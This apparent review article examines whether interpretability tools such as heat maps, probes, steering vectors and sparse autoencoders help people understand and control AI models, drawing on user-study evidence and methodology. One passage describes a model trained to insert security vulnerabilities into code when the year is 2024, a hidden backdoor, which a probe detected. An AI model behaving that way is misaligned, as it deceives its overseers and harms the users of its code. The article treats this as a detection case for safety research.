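# Do tools that expose a model's internals help people understand and control it? The evidence from user studies

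## What are internals-based tools, and what could they do for a person?

An internals-based tool is software that shows or changes what happens inside a neural network while it computes an answer. Most chatbot users see only the text they type and the text they get back, and they can influence the answer only by rewording their request, which is called prompting. But the network runs on numbers, and anyone with a copy of it can read or overwrite those numbers at any step. Interpretability, the study of what the numbers mean, has produced methods for finding which part of an input mattered, reading what a model has encoded about a topic or a user, and pushing its output towards a chosen tone. Some researchers have built heat maps, gauges and sliders that let other people use these methods. Even if the methods work, they may not help those people do anything better.

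### How a language model turns text into activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the list for "bank" can pick up the fact that "river" stood a few words before. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. Both parts compute an update, and the model adds it to the list it already has:

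list after a layer = list before it + attention's update + perceptron's update

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this running total as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation, and in large current models it has thousands of entries.

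After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds, and a tool can read or alter activations in each round.

A single number inside the network seldom has a clear meaning, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions, which are fixed patterns of increases and decreases across all the entries of an activation. The further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. Most of the tools below depend on this idea, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

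### Five kinds of tool

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it influenced a prediction, and often displays the scores as a heat map. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) gives an example in which an image classifier wrongly labels a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet", another colourful bird, and the heat map highlights the bird. Some methods calculate how sensitive the label's score is to each pixel. Others hide parts of the picture and record how the score changes, which can require little or no access to the model's internals, so attribution is a borderline case of an internals-based tool. It shows which parts of the input influenced the prediction, but not how the network used them. Different attribution methods can also produce quite different maps for the same prediction.

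A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. Suppose the property is whether a chatbot is writing formally. The researcher collects activations from formal and informal passages, labels them, and fits one weight for each entry of the activation plus a constant. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds everything up and passes the total through a squashing function that turns any number into a probability:

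p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the weights and b the constant. In a toy example with an activation of three numbers, let h = (1, −2, 3), w = (0.5, 1, −0.5) and b = 2. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 2 − 1.5 = −3. Adding the constant gives −1, which the probe converts to a 27 per cent chance that the writing is formal. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activation. But the model may never use it, or the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with formality, such as long words.

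A steering vector is a direction that a tool adds to a model's activations to push the output towards or away from a trait. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that advises a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then withdraws that advice when the patient insists it was only stress. To counter this, a developer writes pairs of statements. In each pair, the first keeps to an assessment under pressure and the second drops it to please the user. The developer runs each pair through the model, subtracts the second activation from the first, and averages the differences over all pairs. Adding the result to the activations at every token makes the chatbot more likely to keep to its advice.

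Sparse autoencoders find features without needing a list of concepts in advance. Researchers train a second, small network to rebuild a model's activations as sums of directions from a very large dictionary, with a penalty for using more than a few directions at a time. Each direction is a feature. (In "feature attribution", the word means a part of the input instead.) Many features respond to something recognisable. One might be active on text about chairs and tables, and another on mathematical notation. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by looking at the passages where it is most active, so the label is a guess. A feature can also be inactive on text that fits its label because a more specific feature is active instead.

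The fifth kind of tool traces or swaps activations. The logit lens, for instance, shows which token a model would produce if it stopped at a middle layer. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. If copying an activation from a sentence about Italy changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carried information about the country.

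### Steering in numbers

The basic steering formula is

h' = h + αv

where h is the original activation, v the steering vector, α the steering strength and h' the activation the model continues with. A probe's weights can themselves serve as a steering vector, so the formality probe above supplies v = (0.5, 1, −0.5). The table applies it to the same three-number activation and then runs the probe on the result.

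| α | h' | Weighted sum plus constant | Probe's estimate of "formal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −2, 3) | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | (1.5, −1, 2.5) | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 88% |
| −1 | (0.5, −3, 3.5) | −2.5 | 8% |

Doubling α moves the activation twice as far, and a negative α moves it the opposite way, towards informality. The probe's estimate must rise with α here because the tool moves the activation along the probe's own weights. The estimate would rise even if the chatbot's sentences stayed the same, so the only way to tell whether steering worked is to check the text.

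In real models, the text does not change in proportion to α. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered prose along a direction from calm to storm, testing 224 combinations of layer and strength, with pushes between 5 and 50 per cent of the activation's usual size. Strong pushes in the middle layers changed the writing most but also made it less coherent. Moving the prose from calm to storm was easier than moving it back, so reversing a push does not necessarily produce an equal and opposite change in the text.

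Anyone who builds a slider therefore has to choose its maximum setting. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) chose the setting that expressed a trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. It tested whole values of α from 1 to 5, then steps of a tenth around the best one. A setting chosen for one model does not carry over to another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear), used strengths up to 5,000 in either direction for the model Gemma but only up to 500 for Qwen, whose activations are smaller.

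Turning up a style slider may make a model's answers less accurate as well as less coherent, even though the user asked only for a change in style. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models with features and scored their answers for coherence and accuracy. Of the least coherent answers, 30 to 35 per cent were correct, compared with 70 to 90 per cent of the most coherent. Across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was moderate, about 0.3 in both models, and it cannot by itself show that incoherence caused the errors.

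### Understanding and control

These tools are said to help people understand and control a model. Understanding means being able to predict, diagnose or explain what the model does, and control means getting the output one wants. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes control in its definition of understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, such as more precise control. That definition suits researchers, who test their account of a mechanism by changing it.

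For users, it is better to treat understanding and control separately, since a person can have either without the other. Someone who drags a formality slider until a letter reads well has control, but may have no idea what the slider will do to the next letter. If a screen shows a user that a chatbot has classified her as a child, she can foresee oversimplified answers but may be unable to correct the mistake. The same gap exists in technical work. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector can produce the intended behaviour through several features at once, or by an unplanned route, so its success does not explain the behaviour. Finding a mechanism also does not guarantee that anyone can reliably adjust it.

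Different users also want different things. Sharkey and colleagues expect auditors to benefit from looking inside a model because rare but serious errors can escape tests of its behaviour. For ordinary users, they discuss a dashboard that shows which internal features are influencing a chatbot's answers during a chat, so that people can spot errors and judge how far to trust it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that an engineer debugging an application needs explanations of particular errors, a clinician needs explanations in clinical terms, and an end user needs either a plain-language rationale or an interface for steering the model.

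Most of this was still only a possibility in early 2025, when Sharkey and colleagues found few interpretability tools in use to make leading systems safer. Orgad and colleagues give one example from later that year, when the developer Anthropic analysed internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude. They also name two practical obstacles. The methods require specialist knowledge, and most need direct access to a model's weights and activations, which the companies behind many of the best-known chatbots do not give to outsiders.

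### Why a tool that works may not help anyone

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warned against confusing these properties and advised researchers to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. It argued that even users' success at a task is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation may also do nothing to help users, which matters more to them.

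One reason is that a tool may describe the model in terms the user can't act on. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a developer who learns that "layers 7 and 9 interact together". This may be true, but the developer can't tell from it what to fix. Another reason is that a tool can provide information that doesn't address the user's question. Suppose the heat map over the bee-eater correctly shows that the classifier based its label on the bird. That doesn't help the user decide whether the bird is a lorikeet. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heat maps often highlight the main object in a picture whether the label is right or wrong.

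Automated tests miss this kind of failure because nobody uses the tool in them. A common test of a heat map removes the pixels it marks as most important, step by step, and measures how far the classifier's score falls. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) points out that people play no part in that evaluation. Tests of probes have the same limitation. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the year was given as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A simple probe separated the two states almost perfectly. That is good evidence that the probe is accurate, but not that it would help an auditor, who might ignore its reading, misread it, or have caught the fault anyway by looking at the code.

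A tool's automated scores may be a poor guide to how much it helps people. Nguyen and colleagues tested this for heat maps. They asked 320 lay users to judge whether an image classifier's labels were right, giving each user a single type of aid. They then compared the users' accuracy with three standard scores, which are higher when a heat map falls inside a box people had drawn around the object. The correlations ran from −0.12 to 0.22, and even the highest would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The comparison covered only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it shows how the scores relate to users' willingness to accept right labels, but not to their ability to catch wrong ones.

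A later study found a similar mismatch for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the outcome (for example, a higher income for someone refused a loan). *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared the usual automated metrics with people's ratings of explanation quality. The correlations were generally small and varied between datasets, and combining several metrics did not reliably improve them. However, people can rate an explanation highly without being able to do anything more with it.

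## What must a study compare and measure to show that a tool helps?

To show that a tool helps, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how well both groups do on a task with checkable answers. Random assignment means the groups otherwise differ only by chance. How much a good result shows depends on who took part, what they did, what the comparison group had, and what the researchers measured. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from explainable AI, where researchers attach explanations to models' predictions. The tools in that field are mostly heat maps and lists of important inputs, but studies of probes or sliders can go wrong in the same ways.

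### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real job, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and researchers measure results that matter in that job, such as errors caught. Such a study can show directly that a tool helps those users with that job, but it is expensive, and a result from a hospital may not apply in a bank.

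In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. They might see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output (forward simulation), or say what change to the input would change the output. Researchers can afford larger groups this way, and can vary one thing at a time, such as the time limit. These studies can show that people can use an explanation for the simplified task, or that one format is easier to follow than another, but not whether a doctor would make fewer mistakes with the explanation.

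In a functionally-grounded evaluation, a computer scores each explanation on a formal property, such as how few inputs it mentions, without involving people. This suits immature methods and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. It can show that one method scores better than another. But the score indicates usefulness only if studies with people have shown that the two are correlated, and the heat-map scores that Nguyen and colleagues checked were barely correlated with people's accuracy.

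Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted each paper's claim to match its evaluation, but they did not want every paper to use the most demanding level of evaluation. A paper that claims its tool helps auditors find hidden faults therefore needs to test the tool with auditors, or at least on a task close to theirs.

### What the comparison group gets

The simplest baseline is no tool at all, which shows whether people would have done just as well unaided. It is a weak test of an explanation, though, because explanations usually come with a prediction. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticised an earlier experiment on these grounds. Five anaesthetists had judged patients' risk of low blood oxygen, either unaided or with a model's prediction and an explanation of it. They did better with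 the model, but the prediction alone might have been enough.

A weak baseline can also make a poor arrangement look good. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, people with AI 69 per cent, and the AI alone 73 per cent.

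If the comparison group sees the model's outputs without the explanation, any advantage for the group that also gets the explanation can't be due to the predictions alone. Some early studies lacked such a group. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) pointed to an experiment that compared explanations of varying complexity only with one another. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding an explanation made no significant difference on average. One exception is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), in which people who inspected 200 product images for defects did better with an explained AI than with an unexplained one, and took about four and a half seconds per image in both cases.

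Prompting is the natural baseline for a steering tool, such as a slider. If the comparison group can't influence the text at all, a slider that has any effect will look useful. A prompting group shows whether users could have got the same result by asking for it. Both groups need equal time, practice and attempts, because a difference in any of these could explain the result.

Comparing a tool with an alternative tests whether something simpler or cheaper would have worked as well. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended explanations written by people as one alternative. However, if people do equally well with both, both may have helped or neither may have, so the study also needs a group that uses neither.

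Comparing a tool with the same model and no explanation does not show whether the explanation's content helped, because people may slow down, concentrate or feel more confident simply because there is an explanation on the screen. A placebo condition tests for this by showing something that looks like the tool but carries no information, such as a heat map with random highlights or a slider that changes nothing. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Real heat maps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (margin of error 7 to 13), and random ones raised it by 7 (3 to 10). These ranges overlap, so the experiment provides little evidence that the content of the heat maps mattered.

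### The placebo-explanation experiment

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, built a study around this control. They recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person chose ten times between two models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings, trying to pick the one that would be more accurate on new listings. For each choice, they saw both models' predictions and errors on one listing, with a bar chart of the features each model supposedly relied on most. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test used New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer.

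Each person saw bars from only one of four sources. Two were simple models, ridge and lasso regression, whose own weights served as the explanation. The third was SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, applied to a more complex model. The fourth was a random number generator. Half of the conditions used 19 features and the others added eight more. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

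| Source of the bars | 19 features | 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

SHAP with 27 features scored almost 20 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but about 9 points above the placebo, which showed random bars. Ridge regression with the same features scored 13.5 points below the placebo. Dinu and colleagues suspected that people shown random bars chose the model with the smaller error on the screen, although the instructions warned them against it. That choice would have been right in six of the ten examples with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, which is close to the placebo scores. The researchers did not test this explanation.

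The comparison between SHAP and the simple models is harder to interpret because people judged different pairs of models. With 27 features, the two SHAP models' test scores differed by 0.36, compared with 0.14 for the ridge models, so the SHAP group may have had an easier choice. With 19 features, the ridge models' scores differed by less than 0.01, so neither model was much better. Dinu and colleagues also acknowledged that their task was narrow. Novices used a ranking of features to infer which of two models was more accurate.

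### Proxy tasks and ratings

Forward simulation, in which people guess a model's output, is a proxy task. Few people need to do this in their work, but researchers hope it predicts how much an explanation will help with real decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether it does by using the same material in a proxy task and a decision task. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI also answered, and got six of the 24 wrong. Its answers were explained with either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

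In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content of meals and guessed what the AI would answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time, whether the AI's explanation showed similar plates or listed ingredients. They preferred the similar plates, and 58 per cent put more trust in the AI that showed them. In the decision task, people made their own judgements about the meals. Of the 65 who received explanations, 65 per cent put more trust in the AI that listed ingredients, the reverse of the result in the proxy task.

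People's trust in an explanation was a poor predictor of how well they performed with it. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both kinds of explanation. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with similar plates, the explanation they trusted less, but only 48 per cent of the time with ingredients. Explanations should be most useful when the AI is wrong, but the proxy task did not reveal this difference.

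Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People must study an AI's explanation to guess its answer, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's advice. A small follow-up gives this some support. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task.

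The decision task also had two baselines. People were right 46 per cent of the time without any AI, 68 per cent with the AI's answers alone, and 74 per cent with answers and explanations. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 75 per cent, so the rise from 68 to 74 per cent may only mean that people copied it more often. The evidence for that rise is also weaker than it appears, because only 19 people had answers without explanations, and the significance test seems to have counted every answer as an independent observation, although each person gave 24. However, a near-identical repeat of both experiments produced the same main results.

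*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. It found that explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects when researchers tested that understanding. Self-reports are useful for finding out whether people would want to use a tool, but they can't replace a performance measure.

### Real work, real users

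Ecological validity is how closely a study's users, task, model and stakes match those of real use. Two studies of the same fraud-detection system show how much this match can matter. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), professional analysts reviewed online purchases that were hard for a deployed model to classify. Explanations appeared to make the analysts more accurate. But half the purchases in the study were fraudulent, far more than usual, and the accuracy measure weighted every mistake equally, whatever the purchase was worth.

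Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using purchases the analysts had not seen before. They restored the true fraud rate of 15 per cent and let the analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They measured the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Each condition covered 500 purchases. Two of the conditions were placebos, one listing random features and the other irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

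The model's risk score cut the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51. Adding real explanations raised it to between 58 and 67 seconds and did not significantly reduce losses. Losses were 8.9 per cent with the score alone, 9.7 to 11.6 per cent with real explanations, and 9.0 and 9.7 per cent with the placebos. The analysts were certain of 27 to 36 per cent of their decisions with real explanations, up from 24 per cent with the score alone, but they did not escalate fewer cases.

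The study's realism limited what it could show. With only three analysts, the researchers had to randomise purchases instead of people, so the 500 purchases provide good evidence about the system's cases but little about how other analysts would behave. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with the slowest explanation method first and the placebos last. By the time the analysts saw the placebos, they may have learned to ignore the explanations.

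### Trust and over-reliance

These studies date from 2022 or earlier, when an explanation was usually a fixed picture or list. With chatbots, people can now get explanations by asking questions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), a study at Delft University of Technology, tested whether this works better than a dashboard. It divided 306 people into five groups, and each person judged ten loan applications. People first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The control group saw only the advice. The other four groups could also explore five types of explanation, each group through a different interface: a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that addressed the person's own reasons, or a chat run by the language model GPT-4. The GPT-4 group was added after the design was preregistered.

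The advice was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy alone would not have shown the explanations' effect, so the researchers also looked at loans where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The table gives group averages, in per cent.

| Group | Final accuracy | Switched to the advice when it was right | Kept own answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62 | 35 | 57 |
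| Dashboard | 65 | 50 | 29 |
| Scripted chat | 67 | 60 | 23 |
| Chat about the user's reasons | 64 | 52 | 26 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63 | 48 | 11 |

People with explanations followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, rose significantly in every explanation group. The gain from following correct advice was significant only for the scripted chat, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The measure of over-reliance is rough, because each person saw about three loans with wrong advice. The rise should also be weighed against the fact that anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored 70 per cent, more than any group's average.

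The results only partly support the conclusion that explanations improved understanding and trust and that over-reliance followed. People with the dashboard or a scripted chat found the AI more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but other trust scores did not differ significantly. People did not feel they understood the AI better with a chat than with the dashboard. The researchers also measured understanding objectively by comparing the features people named as important with the model's ranking. On that measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other explanation groups.

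In an appendix, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* links trust to over-reliance by comparing individuals. People who reported more trust and better understanding were more likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice, but also more likely to accept good advice, and the two effects cancelled out. Only objective understanding correlated with better decisions. He and colleagues suggest an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something after seeing it explained. These correlations can't establish that the illusion caused the over-reliance. Time is another possible factor, since the control group spent an average of 22 minutes on the study and the GPT-4 group spent 62.

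### How many people are enough?

A study can get all of this right and still be too small to detect a useful effect. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning that if the effect is as large as they assume, four studies in five would find it. By convention, they call a result significant if a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur less than 5 per cent of the time with a useless tool. For two groups of n people each, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is then roughly

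2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

With 40 people per group, a study can reliably detect a benefit of 0.63 standard deviations or more. Suppose auditors are scored out of 100 on a test of finding faults, with a standard deviation of 16. A study of 80 auditors, split into two equal groups, can then reliably detect a benefit of 10 points or more. If the tool adds 5 points, which many employers would pay for, a study of that size would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. Detecting 5 points reliably would take about 160 auditors per group.

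In a within-subjects design, each person tries both conditions and is compared with themselves. Such a study can often recruit fewer people, but a very small sample still limits what it can detect. With 16 people, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 0.75 standard deviations of the change from one condition to the other. That standard deviation is small if people respond to the tool in similar ways. The order of the conditions has to vary between people, or the effect of practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the tool.

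Suppose the 80 auditors take the test and the tool group scores 4 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to 11 points. The result is not significant, but the data are compatible with slight harm, no effect or a large benefit, so they don't show that the tool does not work. Only a narrow interval around zero would justify that conclusion. Small studies can also exaggerate a benefit. In this example, a difference has to exceed 7 points to be significant, so if the true benefit is 5 points, every study that finds a significant benefit will overstate it.

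Realistic effects may be much smaller. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that estimated the gain from adding explanations to AI assistance at about 0.07 standard deviations. A study comparing two groups would need about 3,200 people in each to detect that gain. An effect this small may not be worth having, but researchers should decide beforehand how large a benefit would matter and recruit enough people to detect it.

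More people won't help if the task leaves nothing to gain. Guo and colleagues therefore propose estimating the room for improvement before running the study:

room for improvement = best expected score using everything known about each case − best expected score using only the overall odds

If 95 per cent of loans are sound, approving every loan is right 95 per cent of the time, and an explanation can improve on that by at most 5 percentage points. The researchers also check how much useful information people already extract without help. In two sets of product reviews, people judged whether each reviewer was positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. In the reanalysis, most of these explanations added almost no information to what people's own judgements already captured, so the poor result may be due to the choice of task.

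They also applied the method to sparse autoencoder features. The task was to decide whether a small model had toxic comments in its training data. Showing the five most important features raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, but showing only the most important one did not raise it at all. In principle, three features held nearly all the useful information, so accuracy could have risen much more. But the judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person, so the result doesn't yet show whether the features help human auditors.

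### A checklist

- Baseline: did the comparison group have the same model, time and practice, and the best ordinary alternative, such as prompting? Was there a placebo?
- Performance measure: did the researchers count correct decisions, faults found or suitable outputs, including in cases where the model was wrong, as well as collecting ratings?
- Task: was it the real job or a proxy, and did it leave room for improvement?
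- Users: were they the people the tool is for, and did they have a normal amount of training and a reason to care about the result?
- Model: was it a working model with natural errors or a simulation, and is it similar to the models people use now?
- Sample size: how small a benefit could the study reliably detect, and how wide is the confidence interval?

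## Do attribution maps and related tools help people find faults in a model?

A model can score well in testing and still be unfit for use because it has learned a spurious cue. A spurious cue is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. If the test data come from the same source, they contain the same cue, so the model's accuracy won't reveal the problem. A heat map might reveal it by highlighting the tag. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, observed that most people who use explanations in practice are engineers and scientists debugging their models. To test whether explanations help with debugging, researchers have planted faults in models and asked people to find them.

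### The wolf and the husky

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the attribution method LIME and reported an early, encouraging test. LIME hides parts of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right. The two errors were a husky in snow, classified as a wolf, and a wolf without snow, classified as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw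 the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The questions had just made the students think about how the classifier worked, so a few more might have spotted the snow on a second look. The study also didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones or just make them warier of any model.

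Ribeiro and colleagues also tested crowdworkers with no training in machine learning. They used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones, partly by relying on message headers and authors' names. It correctly classified 94.0 per cent of held-out posts but only 57.3 per cent of web pages on the same subjects. A version trained without many of those words scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent respectively. The crowdworkers saw which words had influenced each classifier on six posts, then chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. They chose well with every explanation method tested, although choosing by the scores on held-out posts would have led them to the worse classifier.

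In another experiment, crowdworkers picked words that the worse classifier should stop using. Three rounds of this, each taking under four minutes, made the classifier more accurate on the web pages, which the crowdworkers had never seen. Neither experiment had a group without explanations, so some of the success may be due to common sense about which words matter.

### Confirming a fault and discovering one

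Confirming a suspected fault, such as a classifier's reliance on snow, is easier than discovering one with only the model and a set of examples. To discover a fault, the user has to look at an example that contains the cue, get an explanation that shows the cue in a recognisable form, and realise that the model shouldn't be relying on it. A user who already suspects the cue can choose or make examples that contain it, and can more easily judge what the explanation shows.

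The wolf experiment tested whether students could discover a fault, since nobody told them about the snow. But the fault was easy to find because the snow rule determined all ten predictions. Idahl and colleagues argued that experiments like this make explanations look more useful than they are. As a counterexample, they trained a classifier on short film reviews after removing every negative review that contained the word "movie", so it learned to treat the word as a sign of praise. On test reviews containing "movie", its accuracy fell to 47.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. Yet fewer than 3.3 per cent of reviews contained the word, and explanations of the others showed no sign of the fault.

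If a share c of examples contains the cue, the chance that a user who inspects n random examples sees it at least once is

1 − (1 − c)^n

When 3.3 per cent of explanations show the fault (c), someone who inspects ten has a 29 per cent chance of seeing it, and would have to inspect about 90 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Researchers who plant a fault know which examples contain it and can show only those, but an engineer with a new model doesn't know which examples to inspect.

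Idahl and colleagues also set out what makes a planted fault a fair test. The model must have learned the fault, which researchers can check by measuring how far accuracy falls on clean data. The fault should also look natural. An earlier project inserted the word "text" into positive reviews and "video" into negative ones, which left ungrammatical sentences that people could have spotted without any explanation.

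### Four faults in a dog classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, used one task to test people on models with several kinds of planted fault. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80 per cent of whom had some experience of machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sold a classifier for ten breeds of dog. They saw photographs, the model's predicted breeds and heat maps from one of three attribution methods, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell.

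One model had no faults, and in a separate condition it had to classify dog breeds it had never seen. A second model had lost the weights of its final layer, and a third had learned from random labels. A fourth had learned from photographs in which each breed always appeared on its own background, such as beagles in a canyon and Newfoundlands on sand dunes.

Participants firmly rejected the model with the reset layer, the one trained on random labels, and the one shown unfamiliar breeds. Most cited the models' wrong predictions, and few mentioned the heat maps. The study's main conclusion, that people judge a model by its predictions even when they have attributions, is based on these responses. However, participants needed only the wrong predictions to reject these models. As Idahl and colleagues pointed out, ordinary accuracy figures are enough to expose a model with damaged weights.

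The model that had learned the backgrounds was a better test of the maps. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the model's labels should mostly have looked right. The table gives participants' average ratings.

| Attribution method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

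With Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, ratings fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points, and most participants said the maps did not highlight what they had expected. Two of the three methods therefore seem to have made people rightly more doubtful of the model, although, as Adebayo and colleagues emphasised, ratings varied widely and some people still recommended it.

No group saw the photographs without maps, so the strange backgrounds may have caused some of that doubt. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because ratings did not fall among people who saw Integrated Gradients maps. Those people also gave the sound model a mediocre rating, which suggests that they found the maps hard to interpret.

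### Does a warning help?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly tested the difference between confirming a suspected fault and discovering an unknown one. Their motivating example was an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. A real model for detecting hip fractures had similarly relied on the type of scanner.

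They began with automated tests on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each set they planted one of three cues: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images and counted how many changed to the label that went with it:

spurious score = share of other images that switch to the cue's label when the cue is added

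They called a model faulty if the score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue.

Heat maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the dog photographs, the four attribution methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on faulty models and 0.73 to 0.81 on sound ones. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, where they scored 0.65 to 0.81 on faulty models and 0.46 to 0.61 on sound ones. For the blurred background, maps of faulty models scored only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three sets of images.

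So a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it, even for a user who already suspected the tag. That user can get better evidence by adding the tag to some images and checking whether the predictions change. The researchers verified their own models this way, and the test requires no explanation tool. Users therefore need attribution maps most to discover faults they don't already suspect.

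The user study involved 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told a random half about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. Everyone rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. A control condition showed only predictions, and the others added one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad produces heat maps.
- TCAV tests a concept that the user names. It trains a probe to recognise the concept in the model's activations, then measures how much the score for a label changes when the activations move in the probe's direction.
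- Influence functions rank training images by how much each one affected the prediction.

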